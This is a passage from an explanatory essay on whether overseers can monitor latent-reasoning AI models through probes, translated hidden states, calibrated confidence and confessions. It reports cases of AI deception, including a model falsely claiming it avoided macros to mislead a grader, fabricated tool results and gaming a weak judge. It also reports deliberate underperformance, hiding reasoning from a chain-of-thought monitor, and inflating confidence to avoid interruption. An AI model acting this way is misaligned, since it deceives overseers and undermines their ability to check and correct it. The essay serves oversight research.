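A case from Anthropic gives this reply some support. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A method for translating hidden states into text, described below, produced references to deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer.

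The conflict appeared where an overseer would want to look. But the model had given the right answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the mismatch, not planned to deceive anyone. They also studied episodes in which Opus kept writing 48 although its own calculations gave 24, and seemed increasingly frustrated. They suspected it had memorized wrong answers from its training data. Both episodes deserved inspection, but the conflict did not show whether the model had a bad aim. A model might also pursue a bad aim without any conflict if it had no competing tendencies.

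### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. If 10 episodes in 10,000 are bad, a detector that catches 80% of them and misfires on 5% of the rest will raise 8 true alarms and about 500 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the misfire rate would have to fall to 0.08%.

Guan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases caught by the share of harmless cases correctly passed, because the product doesn't depend on how common bad cases are. The alarm with 500 false positives scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, about three times the 0.25 expected from guessing. A good score therefore doesn't mean that inspectors will have a manageable workload.

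The alarm is still useful for deciding where to look. It cuts the number of episodes to inspect from 10,000 to about 508 and raises the share of bad ones from 0.1% to 1.6%. If a second check then caught 90% of the bad episodes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about seven true alarms and five false ones would remain, provided the errors of the alarm and the second check were unrelated.

The second check can use the chain of thought when a model reasons in text, but with a latent-reasoning model it may be limited to actions and final answers, which usually reveal much less. Guan and colleagues doubt that developers could use future systems safely with only this evidence unless monitors become much better.

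The second check would also miss the two bad episodes that raised no alarm. If the alarm responds to signs of trouble, those could be the episodes in which the model pursued a bad aim most competently.

### Probes for a particular behaviour

Overseers can also train a probe to detect a particular behaviour directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how well this works when the reasoning is latent. The behaviour was reliance on a hint, which can stand for a model using a leaked answer or going along with a user's opinion without saying so.

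The researchers gave each model the same question with and without a hint, a remark in which the user suggests an answer. They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer only when the hint was present. The monitors saw only the output for the version with the hint, so they had to infer whether the hint had changed the answer. The hints were always correct, because wrong hints would have made the monitors' task too easy. A model that repeats an unusual wrong answer has almost certainly taken it from the hint.

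All the models came from Llama 3.2 1B. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two used latent reasoning methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. Like Coconut, both methods feed hidden states back in as input. CODI trains the model to match the hidden state it has just before the answer when it writes out the steps. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each latent step into the corresponding written one.

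Some of the models didn't rely on the hint at first. CODI's accuracy on mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the hint was present. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further, until they got more than 90% of hinted questions right.

The table gives the average AUROC for detecting reliance on the hint, first on the datasets used to train the monitors and then, after the arrow, on a new dataset of the same kind. The first number is the second plus the reported loss, so it may be off by 0.01. For "translated steps", a language model trained as a monitor read lists of the vocabulary tokens closest to each latent step.

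| Model | What the monitor read | Mathematics | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Visible output | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Visible output | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Visible output | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
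| CODI | Translated steps | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| CODI | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Visible output | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Translated steps | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

On mathematics problems, overseers who could read the hidden states lost little when the reasoning was latent. Written reasoning was useful on these problems because models often did their own calculation and then gave the hinted number instead. Their answer contradicted their last written step in 79% of cases where they relied on the hint, and in 4% of cases where they did not.

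Written reasoning gave no advantage in common-sense question answering. A model can write plausible support for almost any option, and the chosen option was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of cases of reliance, compared with 7% of other cases. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the reliance cases with reasoning from an unrelated question, the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which confirms that the monitor was detecting mismatches.

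SIM-CoT's decoder did not help, although it is meant to make latent steps readable. On the common-sense questions, it translated every step into a fragment beginning with "People".

The probes did worse on the new datasets. Their losses were small on mathematics, but on question answering CODI's probe lost 0.17 and SIM-CoT's probe lost 0.25, leaving SIM-CoT's close to chance. The probe on the model with written reasoning lost only 0.05. An overseer's probe that works in testing could therefore lose much of its accuracy when users ask different kinds of questions.

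Ferreira and colleagues conclude that in this setting, monitorability depends more on the task and on access to hidden states than on whether the reasoning is latent. But probes at the answer did just as well on the model with no reasoning steps, so their success is little evidence that overseers can read latent reasoning. Probes restricted to the latent steps found some of the signal and did better than monitors that read translations of the same steps.

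These probes detect when a model relies on a hint, but they provide no evidence that the model keeps track of this reliance, so they do not test metacognitive signals. Some of their accuracy may also come from recognising hard questions, as Bulut showed for other probes, because a model that almost always accepts correct hints relies on them mainly for questions it would otherwise get wrong.

The study also used only one small base model, and the researchers had trained the behaviour into it. They could label examples because they knew what they were looking for. An overseer who hasn't thought of a particular kind of misbehaviour can't train a probe for it, but might still notice it in a chain of thought.

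### Do more loops make written reasoning less revealing?

Looped models still write out their reasoning, and if that text stayed informative, overseers would have less to replace. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether it does on eight kinds of task. Each question included a cue, such as the correct answer presented as a user's guess. A monitor judged whether the chain of thought revealed that the model had used the cue. In some runs, the researchers told the model not to reveal the cue.

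Their score adjusts for answers the model would have got right without the cue. Suppose the cue raises the model's success rate on a question from 40% to 80%. At least half of its successes depend on the cue. If the monitor detects the cue's influence in 30% of the successes, the score is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. The score is capped at 100%.

When told to withhold the cue, the smaller Ouro model became less revealing on three of the eight kinds of task as the number of loops rose from four to eight. Its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Its scores on the other five did not fall consistently.

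Neither lower accuracy nor shorter reasoning seems to explain the drop. On logic, the chain of thought grew slightly, from an average of 10,276 tokens to 10,592. In the examples that Wang and colleagues examined, the model with four loops openly worked towards the user's guess. With more loops, it tended either to use the guess to check its own reasoning or not to mention it.

This could mean that extra loops let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. But Ouro was trained with at most four loops, and it solves far fewer competition mathematics problems with eight, so the result may partly reflect running the model with more loops than it was trained to use.

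Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under one of the instructions to withhold the cue, it averaged 78.8%, while the ordinary models scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. Without such an instruction it scored 81.4%, higher than all six. So looped models are not systematically less monitorable, at least at this depth. But the comparison doesn't show how much looping contributed to the drop in Astra's monitorability, because Nanbeige runs its layers only twice and the models also differed in training data and ability.

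The researchers didn't test whether probes could recover what was missing from Ouro's text, so nobody knows whether the model's hidden states become more useful to overseers as its written reasoning becomes less useful.

### Translating hidden states into text

Translating latent steps into words could in principle provide information that confidence signals lack, such as a model's plan and purpose. A simple method works surprisingly well for small latent-reasoning models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, listed the ten vocabulary tokens closest to each latent step in Coconut and CODI models. One problem asked how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lists for Coconut's latent steps contained the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70.

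They then searched these lists for complete correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They found one for 65% to 93% of the problems a model got right, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. Solutions taken from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists weren't so broad that they contained any solution one looked for. However, the search could also use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate for problems answered correctly fell to 8% to 17% for three of the four models, because their latent steps mostly contained results and not the numbers that produced them.

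That search requires a known solution, which an overseer often won't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method for guessing which calculation a latent step represents and testing the guess. If a step seems to be 3 × 10 = 30, they change the 3 in the question to another number and check whether the 30 changes to match. For a Coconut model based on the small language model GPT-2, the method verified a complete solution for 67% of correct answers when every test had to succeed, and for 93% when only one in three had to. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower.

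A failure to find a readable solution could therefore be a sign to an overseer that the answer is wrong, much as a sense of error would be. But the translation then works worst on wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs explained. The method covers only arithmetic, and a list of subtotals doesn't show what the model is trying to do. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that their results may be an artifact of training, because both kinds of model learned from written solutions. Models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining may use steps that don't correspond to any words or numbers.

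Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are more ambitious. They produce a few short paragraphs of English about any hidden state. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, learns to turn a hidden state h into a description V(h). Another, the reconstructor R, learns to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

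error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

For the Claude models in the study, the reconstructed hidden states captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Training rewards a description for how accurately the hidden state can be reconstructed from it, not for being true or clear.

These descriptions have sometimes included a model's purpose for doing something. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a coding task without macros, a kind of shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it had not. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about whoever would grade the task and treated the line as a way to mislead them. It wrote none of this reasoning in its output.

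The method also helped an AI auditor in a test to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. Even with the descriptions, it failed in at least 85% of attempts.

### How often the translations are wrong

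The descriptions often contain false statements. In one example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They advise checking any finding with another method.

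An overseer can check a statement about the text against the text itself, but not a statement about what the model was thinking. The researchers therefore tested indirectly whether the descriptions reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that signs of suspicion appeared in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These signs became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

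*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that these experiments show only that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They don't show that the state is a suspicion, or that the description of it is accurate.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured false alarms in a more concrete case. They gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the episodes in which it made up a result without saying so. The descriptions sometimes showed that the result was made up, in phrases such as "mock license records". About 1% of honest transcripts also triggered this test. In the earlier example with 10 bad episodes in 10,000, even that rate would produce about 100 false alarms.

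The same study found that a short final stage of training with a reward for true statements made the descriptions more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made them vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, limited the growth of false statements by having the reconstructor predict the range of hidden states that would fit a description, rather than a single state.

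Causes are harder than facts to recover from hidden states. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite similar evidence from Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading hidden states, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

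In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) ran the most direct test on unwritten reasoning. They had models solve mathematics problems in a single forward pass and checked whether descriptions of the models' activations revealed the intermediate steps. They concluded that the autoencoders available for open models could do this "possibly, but definitely not reliably". None of these studies applied the method to Coconut, CODI or a looped model.

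### Could latent reasoning be easier to interpret?

Latent reasoning may eventually be easier to interpret than text. Written reasoning may become unreliable, partly because training a model's answers also changes how it writes its reasoning. Latent steps look less like answers, so this training may affect them less. A latent step may also contain a whole thought that text would spread over several words. A translator could then read one hidden state instead of working out how several tokens influence one another.

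Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results are the best evidence for this view, because their models seem to have followed the expected steps. But these were small models doing school arithmetic. Putting more into each step could also make that step harder to read, if one hidden state mixes several thoughts.

The opposing view is that interpretability isn't ready to replace the chain of thought. Written tokens have an advantage because they take their meaning from human text, which gives a model a reason to use them roughly as people do, while nothing comparable ties a latent step to a human meaning.

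Translating the steps into English doesn't fully solve this problem. When Sheffield and colleagues measure opaque serial depth, they don't count text as readable if training has strongly optimised it to encode hidden states, as can happen in a natural language autoencoder. Such text could turn into a private code that still looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have found little sign of this so far, since paraphrasing the autoencoder's descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions of the hidden states. But some early runs that skipped the initial training on summaries produced garbled text, even as their reconstructions improved.

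For now, the evidence favours the cautious view. The successes with latent-reasoning models involve arithmetic whose correct steps researchers already knew. The tools that can describe a purpose make too many mistakes for overseers to rely on them alone. A fairer test of the optimistic view would take a model that learned latent reasoning in pretraining, give it a hidden aim, and measure how often overseers could find that aim in its latent steps.

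Combining these tools with a simpler alarm would also save computation. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript when they looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, which comes to about 25,000 tokens of description per transcript. Doing this for 10,000 episodes would take about 250 million tokens, compared with about 13 million for only the 508 that set off the alarm in the earlier example.

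That saving depends on the alarm, which misses two of the ten bad episodes. Overseers could translate a random sample of the episodes that raised no alarm, but a sample of 500 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two missed episodes.

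## Would the signals stay truthful under training pressure?

The signals probably would not stay truthful if a model's reward depended on what they showed. Developers can train models to state their confidence more honestly on questions with checkable answers, and to admit to misbehaviour. But this training can fail if an honest report leads overseers to do something that reduces the model's reward. Newer models can also control what they write in their reasoning far better than earlier ones could.

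### How a signal could become misleading

Suppose a probe reads a looped model's hidden states and estimates how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. Three kinds of pressure could make that estimate misleading.

Overseers could put *direct pressure* on the signal by reducing the model's reward whenever the probe raises an alarm. The model could then avoid this penalty equally well by making fewer mistakes or by representing its mistakes in a form the probe doesn't recognise.

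Training can degrade the error signal as a side effect, even if nobody uses the probe in training. Rewarding correct answers changes the hidden states, and nothing preserves the signal if the model doesn't need it for its task.

A model could also deliberately distort the signals, for example by reporting high confidence to avoid an inspection. To do this, it would need some control over what the monitor reads.

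Written reasoning faces the same pressures. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) cites studies in which training choices made the chain of thought less informative. In other studies it cites, models left out information that had influenced their answers, even though they had no incentive to hide it.

### Confidence that moves without accuracy

Rewarding people for brain activity associated with confidence can change how confident they are, even if they don't know that the reward is connected to confidence. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) scanned people's brains while they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A classifier learned to distinguish high from low confidence using activity in frontal and parietal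 areas.

Ten of the participants came back for neurofeedback. At the end of each trial they saw a disc, which they tried to make as large as possible because its size determined how much they earned. On two days, the disc was larger when their brain activity resembled the pattern for high confidence. On two other days, at least a week apart from the first two, it was larger when the activity resembled the pattern for low confidence.

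Nine of the ten participants became more confident about the dots after the upward training, and seven became less confident after the downward training. In the first week, upward training raised confidence by about 0.4 points. Accuracy didn't change with either training. The participants could not guess better than chance which training they had received first.

Upward training mainly raised confidence in wrong answers, so confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy (lower meta-d′). This part of the result is tentative because the analysis comparing the two kinds of training found no significant difference between them. The sample was also small and limited to people whose confidence the classifier could read well. Cortese and colleagues argue that the training changed confidence itself, not only how people reported it, but accept that this is hard to prove. Either change would be a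 problem for an overseer who relied on the reports.

Other people can also influence the confidence someone reports. In 2017 Dan Bang and colleagues studied pairs of people making joint decisions (*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*). Each person first answered alone, then saw the other's answer and confidence. The two tended to express certainty about equally often. This works well for people of similar ability, but if one person is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, equal confidence doesn't show whose answer is more likely to be right.

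*Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* tested whether people's private confidence changes along with the confidence they report, inferring private confidence from how much further information they looked for. When people received no feedback on their answers, both their reported and private confidence moved towards their partner's. When they received feedback and had to follow a rule for joint decisions, only their reported confidence did. A reported signal can therefore change while the signal that guides behaviour stays the same.

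### When honesty pays

A *proper scoring rule* gives the best average score for stating the true probability. The squared-error penalty behind the Brier score is one example. For a stated confidence of q, the penalty is (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it reports 0.60, its average penalty is

0.6 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.24

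If it reports 0.95, its average penalty is

0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625

More generally, if a model reports confidence q when its chance of being right is p, its average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Its report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating or understating its confidence lowers its average reward.

Now suppose overseers interrupt the model whenever it reports a confidence below 0.5, and it loses 0.30 in reward each time because it can't finish the task. A model that is right 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.54 if it reports 0.40, but only 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25 if it reports 0.50. Even a model that is certain to be wrong does better by reporting 0.50, for a penalty of 0.25, than by reporting zero, for a penalty of 0.30. A model that maximised this reward would never report a confidence below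 0.5, so the overseers would never interrupt it.

A smaller penalty for interruptions distorts the model's reports less. The model gains by inflating its confidence only if (0.5 − p)² is less than the penalty, where p is its chance of being right. If the penalty is 0.04, a model with a chance between 0.3 and 0.5 scores best by reporting 0.50, but one with a lower chance still scores best by being honest. Overseers would then catch the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong but miss the moderately doubtful ones.

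The scoring rule still works in this example. The problem comes from adding a penalty that depends on the report. Developers could avoid this by making sure interruptions don't affect the reward in training. But a model that had learned to pursue its own goal might still overstate its confidence to avoid interruptions that would interfere with that goal.

### Training models to state their confidence

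Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the squared-error penalty to train a small Qwen model that reasons in text. After each answer, the model stated its confidence and received

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model reports its true chance of being right, p, its average reward is p². It therefore still earns most by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

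Some proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could instead earn zero by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model couldn't always find the answer. They also tested it on six other datasets and compared it with a model trained the usual way, with rewards only for right answers.

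| Training | Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model's statement | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | Model's statement | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward | Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Usual reward | Second language model trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
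| Calibration reward | Model's statement | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely affected accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the usual reward). In a separate math experiment, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The best-calibrated version, which was first trained on sample analyses of uncertainty, lost a lot of accuracy on other subjects.

Training with the usual reward appears to have made the model overconfident as a side effect. After that training, its calibration error equalled the share of answers it got wrong, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets, and its AUROC was 0.50, as one would expect if it said it was almost 100% sure of everything. The reward neither encouraged nor discouraged sounding sure. The original model's confidence had been little better than chance, so there was little useful information to lose.

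The trained statements also did better than a probe, whereas Kale found that probes usually beat stated confidence. But this probe was applied to the model trained with the usual reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether a probe on the calibrated model would have beaten the trained statements.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, with this kind of training, the model learns only from confidence values it already produces. If it says "95%" on every attempt at a question, its right answers receive a reward of 0.9975 and its wrong ones −0.9025. That difference can teach the model to answer correctly but not to say "60%".

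*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after calibration training, models' stated confidence clusters on a few values that right and wrong answers share. The paper instead trains a numerical readout, so the model doesn't have to write its confidence as text. This method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared on mathematics and code, and a similar readout might suit a latent-reasoning model. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written confidence but has the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer.

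### Rewarding confessions

Calibration rewards require answers that developers can mark, and misbehaviour is often harder to check. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need marked examples. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had completed a task, researchers asked it to write a report called a confession. In it, the model listed the instructions it should have followed, said whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties.

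A separate reward model graded the confession only for honesty. The grade did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. This avoids the problem in the interruption example, provided developers don't later penalize what the model admits.

The judge of the confessions can make mistakes too, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty should still usually earn more reward. Suppose a genuine attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more on average. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that has cheated can show exactly how it did so, and the judge can easily check this. Confessing earns more than denying if the judge accepts true admissions more than half the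 time.

OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

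Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of them, for example, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour.

Most failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore depend on how well the model monitors itself for errors.

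Barak and colleagues found that the model became more likely to say that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction after they improved the training. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with chains of thought on OpenAI's monitorability tests. Monitors did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought in many cases, though confessions sometimes helped. Several tests checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not the kind of wrongdoing confessions are meant to reveal. Like probes, confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

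GPT-5 Thinking's confessions remained effective when it had given its main answer without a chain of thought. This is encouraging for latent reasoning, although the model normally reasons in text. While confessing, a model can draw on the hidden states it produced during the task, so it might be able to report reasoning it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether this access makes a model's confessions about its own work more accurate than confessions about another model's work.

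Self-report fine-tuning trains models to admit factual mistakes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that this also made models more willing to admit hidden aims in tests. The paper's own method puts an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model behaves, but later training of the main model could change the hidden states that the reporter relies on.

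### Control over written reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented evidence that models had little ability to deliberately distort their written reasoning. Researchers gave 13 models problems to solve and told them to follow rules in their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were failing to comply, then continued to fail. They had less control when they reasoned for longer, and one small model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

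GPT-6 Astra has much more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In its system card, OpenAI compared chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of them, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In AISI's tests, Astra succeeded 93% of the time and Sol 48%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

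The earlier low scores may have been less reassuring than they seemed. Van Deventer and colleagues found that the scores partly reflected the stock phrases with which models begin their reasoning. Once models had started differently, they could often keep following an instruction.

They also found that control involves more than one ability. Across 12 models, those that were better at adding phrases or changing style tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out, with an average correlation of −0.29. Models with more control over additions and style were generally easier to monitor, while those that were better at leaving things out were often harder. A single control score can hide this difference. Astra improved on all eight kinds of instruction in OpenAI's test, including instructions to avoid certain words.

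Astra sometimes became harder to monitor even when it wasn't told to hide anything. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt mentioned such a monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor detected fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still detected them all.

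Deliberate failure was harder to catch. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection. A monitor that read their chains of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly underperformed on purpose.

But Astra could not hide long calculations. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens while it was programming. A monitor with full access always noticed the extra work. A model with more room for latent reasoning might not need to write such work down.

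Hidden states are not immune to distortion either, because training can produce hidden states that mislead a particular monitor.

### Safeguards and their limits

Developers can avoid direct pressure by keeping a probe's output out of the reward. OpenAI has similarly committed not to put direct training pressure on its leading models' chains of thought. Avoiding direct pressure does not prevent side effects, and developers can still apply pressure indirectly by choosing which models to keep.

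Suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce a bad model, and a probe detects 18 of them. Discarding those 18 reduces the share of bad models from 20% to 2.4% (2 of 82). But the probe missed the two that remain, so running it again won't help. To find them, overseers would need a second probe that had played no part in the selection.

Calibration rewards are a partial exception to the rule about keeping readouts out of training, because they favor accurate reports, whether high or low. An overseer should still check the trained report against a probe that was not used in training.

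To detect side effects, overseers can retest the old probe on new examples after each stage of training and train a fresh probe on the same examples. If the old probe fails and the fresh one works, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, the information may have disappeared, or it may be in a form that a simple probe can't detect. A fresh probe could also lose accuracy on new kinds of questions.

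These tests need correct labels. If a model gives some wrong answers on purpose, a fresh probe trained to predict mistakes will learn from a mixture of honest and deliberate errors. This is a practical concern because Astra can underperform without being detected.

Causal checks can show whether training has cut the link between the signal and the model's behaviour. If changing the signal no longer affects when the model stops, backtracks or declines to answer, the probe may be reading a signal that the model no longer uses.

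Cortese and colleagues suggest a similar test for people. If neurofeedback really lowers people's confidence in what they see, they should give it less weight when they combine it with other evidence. But a signal can pass such a test and still be inaccurate, because misplaced confidence can influence decisions too.

Outsiders can't run these checks on a company's unreleased models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of every internal general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, possibly by interviewing employees, who could also alert them to false statements. Relying on interviews would mean the company didn't have to show the evaluators its designs.

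Companies would also share evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, and outside experts would review it about every six months. The evidence would ideally include stress tests in which researchers prompt or train a model to do something without revealing it in its chain of thought. Each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that an architecture was acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

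The proposal concerns reasoning and communication that people can't read, but doesn't mention confidence or error signals. Measuring opaque serial depth doesn't test whether a probe still reads a model's hidden states correctly. Redwood Research also calls depth an incomplete measure of how much models could communicate with one another through hidden states. Companies could add new probes and causal checks to the six-monthly reviews to test whether a signal that worked in one model still works in its successor.
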